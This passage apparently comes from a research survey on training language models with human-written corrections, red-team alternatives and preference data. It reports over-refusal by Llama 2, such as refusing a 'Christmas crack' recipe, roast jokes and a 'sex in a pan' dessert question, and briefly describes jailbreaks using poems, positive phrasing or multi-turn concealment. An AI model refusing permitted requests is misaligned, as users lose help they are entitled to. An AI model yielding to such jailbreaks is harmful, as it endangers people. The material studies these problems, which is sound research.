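Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning, but not cost learning, on two tasks: summarizing articles and writing emails based on them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user and edited the drafts to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer style. "Strong" users applied every preference in each edit, while "weak" users applied only some. Each type of user had 20,000 training records for summaries and 10,000 for emails. At test time, a strong user edited 200 new drafts. The table shows the average size of the edit relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

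| Method | Summaries, strong users in training | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

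The clearest support for the theory comes from comparing strong and weak users. With weak users, imitation did worse on both tasks and lost nearly all its benefit on summaries, while preference learning (DPO) did not get worse on either. Comparing the two methods with each other gives less clear support. DPO did better than imitation on emails even with strong users, but on summaries with strong users it did worse than no training. DPO models also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. Each result comes from three runs, and for imitation with weak users on summaries, the spread between runs (0.19) was larger than the gap to DPO.

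The researchers tried two ways of combining the methods. An early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the DPO and SFT losses. It was by far the best method on summaries, perhaps because the SFT loss discouraged the repetition, but it was hardly better than no training on emails with weak users. A late ensemble keeps the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models and learns which one to use from the size of each new edit. It is never more than 0.08 behind the best method in any column of the table, compared with 0.15 for the early ensemble, 0.57 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. This ranking held when a different language model played the user at test time.

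These results show that the predicted weakness of imitation can appear in practice. They are weaker evidence about red teamers, because no person edited anything and none of the preferences concerned harm. The late ensemble would also be risky to use for safety, since it can only identify the worse models by giving users their answers. An attacker might also edit a refusal into a harmful answer, which would count against the model that refused.

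### Coactive learning

An older theory does without the balance assumption. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, the system presents an item $y_t$ in each round, such as a list of search results, and the user returns a slightly better one, $\bar y_t$. They measure the quality of this feedback by a fraction $\alpha$:

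$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \ge \alpha\left(U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\right) - \xi_t.$$

$U$ is an item's value to the user, and $y^*_t$ is the best possible item. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the user closes at least 40% of the gap in value to the best item, and $\xi_t$ allows for rounds in which the user closes less of the gap or makes the item worse.

Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each item by a list of features and scores it with a weighted sum. After each round it adds the features of the returned item to the weights and subtracts those of the original. Any feature that the two items share cancels out, much as shared causes do under Lipton's difference condition. The average regret, meaning the average gap between the presented item and the best one, is then at most

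$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ limits the size of the feature lists and $w_*$ contains the true weights. With reliable feedback the first term is zero and the regret approaches zero, even if the user never returns the best item. Small improvements only slow the learning down. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 means that the same guarantee takes 25 times as many rounds. Errors are more serious, because the first term doesn't shrink unless the errors become rarer or smaller. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

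The proof requires the value of an item to be a weighted sum of known features, which is unrealistic for language models. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a more general requirement, that the learner makes few serious mistakes in predicting which of two responses is better. Regret then stays low, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a large network will meet this requirement.

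They also explain why a correction can teach more than a preference comparison. A person writing a correction can supply a good answer directly, but in a comparison the model has to produce one before anyone can prefer it. In the ex-partner example, the starting model gives the full alternative 5% of the time, so fewer than one in ten pairs of its answers would contain it.

### What the writer could have written instead

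How much a correction reveals also depends on what else its writer could have written. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. If $r$ is the reward function that the learner is trying to infer, the probability of choosing option $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\kappa r(c^*)}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa r(c)}},$$

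where $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a preference comparison, the set contains the two answers on display. In a demonstration, where a person shows the ideal behavior, it contains everything the person could have done. For corrections in robotics, it contains all the small adjustments that someone could make to the robot's movement. Jeon and colleagues also describe a simpler reading, called improvement, in which the only options are the original and the corrected version.

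An alternative response can be read as more than one kind of feedback. DPO treats it as an improvement, which shows only that it is better than the unsafe answer. Treating it as a demonstration implies that it is also better than every other reply the red teamer could have written, including a bare refusal or a lecture. The red teamer's decision to write a new response instead of editing the unsafe one may also be informative, since it suggests that no small edit would have been enough. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later. This fits the common practice of running SFT before DPO.

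The stronger reading is risky because the learner has to guess the set of options. Red teamers usually follow a developer's policy, which may rule out responses they would otherwise choose. Suppose the policy forbids offers of help after a refusal, and a learner is deciding whether such offers are worth one unit of reward or nothing. With $\kappa = 3$, a writer who was free to choose would leave out a valuable offer about 5% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time. A learner that sees no offer and wrongly believes the writer was free would conclude, at odds of more than ten to one, that offers are worthless. If it knew about the policy, it would conclude nothing, because the writer had no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that the effects of mistakes about the options range from serious damage to no expected loss.

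### Where red teaming departs from the assumptions

The ideal model is also different when writers follow a policy. Misra and colleagues assume that people edit text for their own use, so the edits reflect what those people need. A red teamer has no use for the reply and writes the alternative to fit the policy, so training on the alternatives moves the model toward the policy as the writers understand it, including any mistakes in it.

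The balance assumption requires edits in both directions, but red-team records contain edits in only one, because people write alternatives only for answers they judge bad. In the ex-partner example, the ratio of 48 to 1 came from counting the occasional softened message that an editor turned into a threat. Without those records, the ratio would be infinite, and the data would show which response was better but not by how much. DPO would then keep pushing the two responses apart, though more and more weakly, for as long as training continued.

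Misra and colleagues' bounds apply to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, whereas attackers look for prompts that the training missed. The coactive bound holds for any sequence of prompts, including one that an attacker chooses. But it limits only the average regret over many rounds, and a single dangerous answer could do great harm while hardly affecting that average. It also assumes that someone corrects the model after each round.

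Edit size is the part of the theory least suited to safety. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "It is safe to mix bleach with ammonia" corrects a potentially lethal error with one word, while rewriting a curt refusal as a friendly one may change every word and prevent no harm. A cost model trained on these two edits would rate the curt refusal as much worse than the lethal advice. Imitation and preference learning avoid training on edit size, but the theorems for both still measure success against an ideal model defined by it. The mathematics would also work with a different measure, such as a rating of harm, but someone would have to supply that rating because the edit does not contain it.

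## How AI developers have collected and used written alternatives

In theory, how much a model gains from imitating written responses depends on how often people write the best one. How often they do depends on who they are, what they see before they write, and what the developer tells them to do. Several developers have published these details, but they were documenting products, so most of their results are for a whole model and don't isolate the effect of the written responses.

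### What writers saw and what developers told them

The procedure closest to the ex-partner example comes from NAVER Cloud, a South Korean company. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company collected safety data for HyperCLOVA X, a family of models for Korean and English. An annotator receives a topic, such as illegal activities, and a method of attack, such as role-playing, and starts a conversation with several versions of the model at once. The annotator scores each reply from 0 to 7 for harmlessness and helpfulness, with the more helpful of two equally safe replies scoring higher. If no reply earns a perfect score, the annotator writes a new one that is safe, helpful and correct. The conversation then continues from the most harmful reply and can last up to seven turns.

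Under this rule, writers work on prompts that every version of the model handled imperfectly. A reply that scores 6 may be only a little vague, so its replacement might differ only slightly, while a reply that scores 0 may have nothing worth keeping. After the first turn, the writer may also have to show how an assistant should recover from something harmful it has already said.

To avoid evasive answers, NAVER told annotators to give information as objectively as they could within safe limits, or to suggest an alternative, instead of rejecting requests outright.

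Touvron and colleagues explain that Meta's annotators worked in a different order for Llama 2, first writing a prompt that might make the model misbehave and then writing the response the model should give. The instructions did not require them to get a bad answer from the model between these steps. Without one, the record can serve as a target for SFT but not as a pair for DPO.

Meta asked writers to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks to the user, then add further information if possible. If a prompt could lead to a problematic response, they were to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. For example, when a user asks the assistant to "roast" them brutally, with swearing, the annotator's published response declines, says that intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, and recommends constructive feedback. A writer following NAVER's guidance might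 well have offered a milder roast instead, because the user had asked to be the target.

Meta also selected its writers carefully. Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second test covered sensitive topics and ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria at least 80% of the time. The third compared their judgments with those of Meta's own team, and in the fourth they wrote responses to at least six prompts. Reviewers then checked the finished work, made small edits and rejected anything that needed major changes. This process selects for agreement with Meta's policy as well as for skill. NAVER required a test of Korean comprehension and taught annotators its ethics principles, but it also allowed for their personal values and safety preferences.

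### Which text reached training

A developer may ask for better responses without training on them. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the instructions that Google gave to people testing LaMDA, an early dialogue model. A tester who provoked an unsafe reply pressed a thumbs-down button and could pick a reason, such as "Misinformation" or "Unfair Bias", from a menu. Testers could also use a text box to note why the reply was unsafe and give "suggestions for better responses".

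The safety training that Thoppilan and colleagues describe uses labels, not these suggestions. Google collected 8,000 conversations and had other crowdworkers check each of LaMDA's replies against a list of safety rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three raters found no violation. Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings, then used the predictions to discard candidate replies predicted to be unsafe before showing a reply to the user. It also used LaMDA's safety and quality predictions to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and fine-tuned the model on them. This training teaches a model to recognize bad replies and to imitate acceptable conversation in general, but it doesn't give the model an acceptable answer to the specific prompt that led to a bad reply.

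Google trained LaMDA on written corrections of factual claims. Crowdworkers looked up the claims in a reply and rewrote it to match what they found, and Google fine-tuned the model to make the same change when given the draft and the search result. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search tool returns 35, and the model is trained to write a sentence with the correct age. The search result shows why the draft was wrong, whereas a safer reply to a threatening request includes no such evidence unless the writer states the reason.

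NAVER turned the scores into ranked pairs of model replies for the reward model and used the written responses as targets for SFT. Each session could produce both an unsafe answer and a person's alternative to the same prompt, but the procedure never paired the two for comparison.

### Meta's switch to preference comparisons

Meta collected only a few thousand written safety responses for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to explain why a topic might be sensitive, to offer further help, and to write safe responses that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta then moved entirely to preference comparisons for this part of the training. Annotators still wrote adversarial prompts, but they now chose the safest of several model responses instead of writing their own.

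Touvron and colleagues give further reasons in discussing fine-tuning generally. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their writing learns to reproduce the worst of it along with the best. The skill of the best writers also limits what the model can learn by imitation. People agree more when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and they can recognize a better answer than they could write. This fits the weakness of imitation that Misra and colleagues predicted.

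The written responses may still have been necessary, since the first few thousand may have made the model's own answers good enough for comparisons to be useful. The switch shows that Meta saw little value in collecting more of them, given how well the model already wrote, but it doesn't show whether preference comparisons would have worked as well from the start.

Meta continued to guide the content of refusals with another technique, called context distillation. It placed an instruction before an adversarial prompt, had the model write an answer, and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. Some instructions included a template for the type of risk. Under the template for criminal requests, the model was supposed to address any immediate danger, refuse, suggest legal alternatives where possible, and encourage the user to rephrase the request.

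Context distillation could produce worse answers than the ones it replaced. Asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy", the model originally explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, it lectured the user about stereotypes and left out the history. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the original.

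### Refusal wording and false refusals in Llama 2

Meta's red teamers noticed that the earliest versions of Llama 2 gave unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later versions generated a statement that the content was not appropriate to discuss, followed by "With that said, here's how". Attackers could also get unsafe answers from early versions by asking for a song or a poem, or by phrasing the request in positive and empowering language. According to Touvron and colleagues, the latest versions resolved the problem of objecting and then complying.

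False refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. In one experiment, Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the amount of safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta then used a classifier to count false refusals on two sets of prompts.

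On ordinary prompts, the count rose from one to eight, or from 0.006% to about 0.05%, which implies a test set of around 16,000 prompts. The second set contained 210 harmless prompts that looked adversarial, many because they contained a word such as "bomb". On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to about 57. An average over ordinary use would barely show this problem.

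The refusals were often detailed. When a user asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, the model called it a dangerous and illegal drug, described the health effects of crack cocaine, and encouraged the user to seek help for addiction. When another asked how to make "a bomb drink" for a party, it warned of danger and illegality and suggested non-alcoholic drinks. Both replies explained the risks and then offered something helpful, as Meta had asked its writers to do. The first gave a good reason for refusing to help someone make crack cocaine, but the user had asked about a sweet. Being able to state a reason for refusing did not ensure that the model applied it to the right requests.

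Another request shows the change in steps. A user who will take part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from Meta's two reward models.

| Share of safety data used | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gives jokes and adds a warning not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Gives jokes and adds a similar warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
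| 25% | Declines, then gives milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Declines and recommends clever, good-natured humor | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Declines in almost the same words | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Touvron and colleagues present this as an example of the model learning not to produce offensive content. Another developer could count the last two rows as false refusals, since people at a comedy roast expect insults. The safety score can be high even when a refusal is plainly a mistake. When asked about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, the model trained on all the safety data advised against sexual activity with a pan. That reply scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness.

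The written responses can't be the only cause of these refusals. A few thousand of them would make up only a few percent of 100,000 safety examples, and Meta varied the total amount of safety data, not the share that people wrote.

### Editing existing responses

Meta later returned to human-written text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes annotators who wrote responses to safety prompts under detailed guidelines, as well as annotators who edited the better of two model answers. Meta found that data from human annotators could contain errors and inconsistencies, especially where a policy was subtle, so it built AI-assisted tools to help check the data. It also collected harmless prompts that resembled adversarial ones, with helpful responses, to reduce false refusals. When it adopted new guidelines on the tone of refusals, it used both model rewriting and human editing to update older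 responses, so not all of the responses could be classed as either human-written or model-written.

*AURORA-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project that relied on review and editing from the start. The team built a safety dataset of 5,000 instructions and responses for an open multilingual model with 15 billion parameters. They filtered existing preference data on harmlessness, filled in templates, and had the responses reviewed and edited for quality and safety. The topics followed a 2023 US executive order on AI and included cyberattacks, weapons and invasion of privacy.

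Fine-tuning on this dataset made the model considerably less harmful, both on existing benchmarks and on the project's own test. In the project's test, four volunteers gave each response −2 points if it was harmful, 1 if it was harmless but unhelpful, and 2 if it was harmless and helpful. Nakamura and colleagues report the total as a percentage of the maximum. A model that unhelpfully refused every prompt would score 50%, well above one that often gave harmful answers. Much of an improvement in this score could therefore come from refusing more often.

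Although the dataset was mostly in English, the model also became safer in other languages, including German, which the project had not specifically targeted. A rule that looked only for particular English words could not explain this, but a rule based on the model's internal representation of those words might, since a multilingual model can represent an English word and its German translation in similar ways. The result is some evidence that the model learned more than the English wording, but it doesn't show that the model learned why the requests were harmful.

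### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved much of this writing to models. Anthropic has models revise their own harmful answers, and OpenAI trained o3 on model-generated answers. People still write the policies these answers have to follow, write attacks, and judge responses.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers still pay people to write complete safety responses. The published procedures for HyperCLOVA X and Llama 3 date from 2024, and NAVER and Meta may have changed them since. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that red teaming in industry is often confidential. They invited 16 industry practitioners to be interviewed, and only three accepted.

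They interviewed 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets, 15 of them PhD students. The study focuses on attack prompts and how practitioners judge the answers, not on writing alternatives. It is relevant here because the choice of prompts determines what a model can learn from the alternatives, and developers reuse prompts across projects. For example, Nakamura and colleagues drew on existing preference data, and NAVER tested HyperCLOVA X on translated and revised prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

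Twelve of the interviewees had created datasets and ten had reused them. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One relied mostly on prompts about illegal acts because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used benchmark because he disagreed with their labels.

Interviewees also complained of repetition. One found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Writing alternatives for such prompts would add many response pairs but few new distinctions.

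Most of the datasets also lacked the longer conversations that NAVER's annotators held. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked with single messages. One who studied longer exchanges had found that a model could refuse a direct question about building a bomb but then give instructions after several turns that concealed the purpose.

Before anyone can write an alternative, someone has to decide that the original answer was unsafe, and interviewees often found that decision hard. Some answers began with a refusal but later included what the user had asked for. Others responded to a dangerous question with fictional instructions that could not have hurt anyone. The volume of data added to the difficulty. One interviewee ran a competition that produced more than 2 million conversations, far too many for people to read. Practitioners commonly used classifiers or language models as judges instead.

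Expert knowledge was also scarce. All the interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. One said that judging an answer about making poison gas requires a professional. Writing a good alternative to that answer may require even more expertise, since the writer must know which chemical facts are safe to include.

### Separating the written responses from everything else

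To measure what written responses contribute, a developer would have to train a second model without them and keep everything else the same. Most published results instead compare a model with an earlier version or a competitor. For example, successful attacks per person per hour on the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming. Meta was refining the model throughout, so the written responses may account for much of this improvement or hardly any.

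The HyperCLOVA X results have the same limitation. Red teamers rated replies in 339 conversations from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe), and the averages were 4.21 for the smaller model, 3.82 for the larger one and 4.23 for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a separate test with 305 attack conversations, 5.93% of attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 7.42% against the larger one. Both HyperCLOVA X models had been through SFT and reinforcement learning, so the scores reflect the rankings as well as the written responses. Because the scores come from attacks, they are also a poor test of whether NAVER's guidance against evasive answers prevented false refusals.

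Comparing programs would not solve the problem, because their writers and policies also differ. NAVER's policy prohibits a model from presenting itself as having human emotions or relationships. Google's rules for LaMDA cover content that promotes alcohol or fireworks, and all of its safety raters were in the United States. An excellent response under one program's policy could therefore be unacceptable under another's. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another said that "that's a good question", a normal reply in English, sounds strange in Korean. Meta found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models even when the vendors had similar instructions.

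One of the oldest projects comes closest to a controlled test. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 short texts, each pairing a question on a sensitive or general topic with a carefully written answer. They fine-tuned control models on a similar amount of well-written text that did not target the same values. Human raters found that the models trained on the 80 answers followed the intended values more closely than the control models or the original GPT-3, and the gains were larger in larger models.

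The control makes it unlikely that good prose alone produced the improvement. But the answers set out positions on topics such as injustice and mental health, and few of them resembled a refusal of a harmful request. The control texts also covered different subjects. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of written answers can change a model's behavior. It does not show whether the reasons in those answers added to the effect of their conclusions.

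## Experiments comparing corrections with preference judgments

Several research groups have compared different kinds of feedback by training copies of the same model on them, a comparison that developers' records seldom allow. Most of these experiments covered chat, summaries or general helpfulness, and only a few covered refusals.

Experiments that change the kind of feedback usually change other things too, so their results need careful interpretation. For example, a developer might train one model with SFT on red teamers' alternatives and another with DPO on pairs of model-written answers. If the first model turns out safer, the cause could be that people wrote the better responses, that those responses differed more from the unsafe drafts, or that the loss was different. Few experiments vary only one of these factors.

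### Ratings, criticism and better replies for a chatbot

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) at Meta collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. They had crowdworkers ask chatbots with internet access for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. For each unsatisfactory reply, they explained the problem in free text and chose whether the search query, the use of the search results, or something else had gone wrong. They then supplied a better query, marked the relevant passage in the results, or wrote a better reply. The resulting dataset, FITS, has more than 14,000 conversations.

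The researchers then trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers judged good in new conversations.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Free-text criticism | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Satisfaction ratings | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
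| Corrections to the faulty component | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component corrections and ratings | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Training on written replies worked better than training on ratings for BlenderBot 2, but worse for SeeKeR. The two kinds of feedback also differed in quantity and in how they were used. In the first round of training data, all 38,523 chatbot replies had a rating, but only 6,601 had a written replacement. The written replies served as SFT targets. The table's results for ratings come from DIRECTOR, a method that adds a second output to the model. This output estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply, and the model combines the estimate with its usual probabilities. Workers rated one reply at a time, so the ratings were not preference comparisons.

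Corrections to the faulty component worked better than corrections to the final reply, especially for SeeKeR. That model writes a query, extracts the relevant information and then composes a reply, so a corrected query can train the query step directly. An assistant that writes a refusal in a single step has no separate step for judging the request. The nearest equivalent might be to correct the written reasoning of a model that reasons before answering, but the FITS experiments did not test this.

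Feedback on one model can also help another. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on component corrections that people had given to models with about 3 billion parameters. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a general model that was given only a few examples of the task. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, so the corrections account for an unknown part of the difference.

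### Turning criticism into corrections

In FITS, criticism did worst for SeeKeR and was among the worst for BlenderBot 2, perhaps because the researchers trained the chatbot to generate the criticism, with a marker to show that it was not an ordinary reply. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) instead used criticism to produce better replies.

JUICER uses feedback on a chatbot's replies to train two helper models. A classifier judges whether a reply is good, and a corrector rewrites a bad reply in light of the criticism. Users of a public chatbot often complain but seldom click a rating button or write a replacement. To imitate this, the experiment kept all the criticism of the FITS training replies but kept the ratings and corrections for only a fifth of them, which left 1,376 written corrections. The classifier labels the unrated replies. For each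 bad reply, the corrector drafts 60 replacements and the classifier picks the best, or drops the case if it finds none good. The chatbot then trains on the human corrections, the replies labeled good and the new replacements.

Training BlenderBot 2 on the 1,376 human corrections alone raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 39.4%. JUICER raised it to 41.9%, and JUICER with DIRECTOR to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that Xu and colleagues had reached with all the labels. The replacements seem to have contributed only part of this gain. On unfamiliar topics, a score for word overlap with human-written replies rose from 15.3 to 17.9 when Shi and colleagues left the replacements out, and to 18.5 when they included them.

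The criticism helped the corrector, whose rewrites scored 20.2 for overlap with human corrections when it could read the criticism and 18.4 when it couldn't. But a complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" gives a corrector little to work with, so the researchers tried to select the cases with usable criticism and kept about 62%. A red teamer's note that an answer is "unsafe" would have the same weakness, but a corrector would know what to remove if the red teamer pointed out that the last line of the message hints at violence.

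Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, compared training on people's criticism with training on summaries written by the same people. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, one annotator chose between two model-written summaries, described the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of the third summary and selected the one that best followed the criticism. SFT on these revisions worked at least as well as SFT on the human summaries at every dataset size tested.

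The human summaries were written with some care, and evaluators preferred them to summaries taken from Reddit 72% of the time. The revisions may have been easier for GPT-3 to imitate because their wording was closer to its own, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. The revisions and the human summaries also differed in who wrote them, and probably in quality.

Scheurer and colleagues got better summaries by combining revisions with preference comparisons than by using either alone. They trained a reward model on the annotators' choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones about half the time (50.8%).

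This approach requires a model that can act on criticism. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion.

Criticism may matter more on difficult tasks. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model to edit another model's answers, using criticism and edits from people who were not allowed to use language models. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the unedited answers scored 85.0. They scored 86.4 when the editing model was given criticism and 84.5 when it was not. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, editing without criticism scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The margins of error on Arena Hard were about 1.5 points either way, so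 its results are only suggestive. The project also excluded potentially unsafe prompts.

### Revisions and fresh answers by the same writer

If a better response comes from a better writer, a model trained on it might improve because of the writer's skill or because of the contrast with the original. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

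- Revisions: Llama wrote an answer, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo improved it while changing as little as possible. The revision was the preferred answer.
- Stronger Preferred: Llama wrote an answer, and GPT-4-turbo wrote its own from scratch. GPT-4-turbo's answer was always the preferred one.
- Own answers: Llama wrote two answers, and GPT-4-turbo chose the better one.
- Other models' answers: the pair came from an existing dataset. Models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the preferred answers.

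Stronger Preferred is the control dataset. Its answers come from the same writer as the revisions but are not based on Llama's drafts. Of the datasets, it is most like a red-team record in which the model writes the bad answer and someone else writes an alternative from scratch.

The researchers used two measures of how similar the answers in each pair were. Shared tokens are the tokens that appear in both answers, as a percentage of those that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. The remaining columns show the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The untrained model scored 41.45%.

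| Dataset | Shared tokens | Edit distance | SFT | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 43% | 1,108 | +0.65 | +0.55 | +2.15 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| Own answers | 39% | 1,258 | +0.65 | +4.00 | +2.45 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | −1.95 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +2.70 |

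Training on revisions with a new loss called APO-zero produced the largest gain, 7.65 points, and closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With the same loss, training on answers GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch lowered the score by 1.70 points, so using a strong model to write the answers was not enough. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a loss that compares two answers will exploit any difference between them, and that many of the differences in Stronger Preferred had nothing to do with quality.

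However, the ranking depends on the loss. With SFT, which never uses the rejected answer, fresh answers did better than revisions. With DPO, training on revisions improved the model much less than training on Llama's own answers. On a later version of the benchmark, DPO did about equally well on those two datasets (+5.05 and +5.20), but DPO on Stronger Preferred still made the model worse (−3.10). This gives developers who have fresh refusals from red teamers a reason to try them as SFT targets before pairing them with the unsafe drafts.

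The 7.65-point gain is also a best case, because each training run produced 18 saved versions of the model and the table reports the best one. The average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points, still the highest in the experiment. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, Llama's own answers led to a larger gain than the revisions (7.63 points against 5.08, each with its best loss).

The similarity measures do not fully explain the result either. Revisions shared 43% of their tokens with the original answer, only slightly more than the 39% that two of Llama's own answers had in common. Some of the changes were also not strictly necessary. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The revisions may have been distinctive because most of their changes were improvements, which token counts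 do not measure.

Above all, the experiment tested general ability, and GPT-4-turbo, not a person, wrote all of the revisions. The researchers asked it to make answers clearer, more correct and more engaging. A red teamer who replaces a threat with a refusal changes the purpose of the answer, unlike a revision that corrects a number, and there may be no small revision that works.

### Which way each answer should move

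APO-zero and APO-down belong to a family of losses called anchored preference optimization (APO). The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, whereas these losses also control which way each answer moves. Let $r(y)$ be $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, and the two new losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(y^+)) + \sigma(r(y^-)),$$

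$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y^+)) - \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-)).$$

APO-zero raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. (KTO-pair, the other loss in the table, compares each answer's change with how far the model has drifted overall.)

In the earlier DPO example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, training raised the log-probability of the alternative by 10 and lowered that of the threatening draft by 10. If training instead lowers the alternative's log-probability by 10 and the draft's by 30, the DPO loss is the same, although the alternative has become less likely. APO-zero favors the first outcome, with a loss of about −0.46, compared with −0.22 for the second. APO-down favors the second, with a loss of about −0.61, compared with −0.15 for the first.

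The right choice depends on whether the preferred answer is better than what the model would usually write. APO-zero did best on revisions, which came from a stronger model. APO-down did best on pairs from other models, whose preferred answers were often worse than Llama's own. A good refusal is better than the threat it replaces, so APO-zero seems to suit the ex-partner example. But if the model already writes better refusals than most annotators, as Meta came to believe Llama 2 did, raising the probability of the annotators' text could make the model worse.

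### Edits that change only a few words

Human edits can be much smaller than GPT-4-turbo's revisions. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, studied a program that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work, changing about 6% of the tokens. Summaries that people wrote independently differed from the model's in about 46% of the tokens.

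The researchers developed a loss for such edits, called SALT, which aligns the draft with the edited version. Training raises the probability of tokens the editor kept or added and lowers that of tokens the editor deleted. For example, an editor who changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin" has kept "patient" and "aspirin", added "doesn't want to", and deleted "one" and "daily". The loss is $-\log p$ for a kept or added token with probability $p$, and $-\log(1-p)$ for a deleted token.

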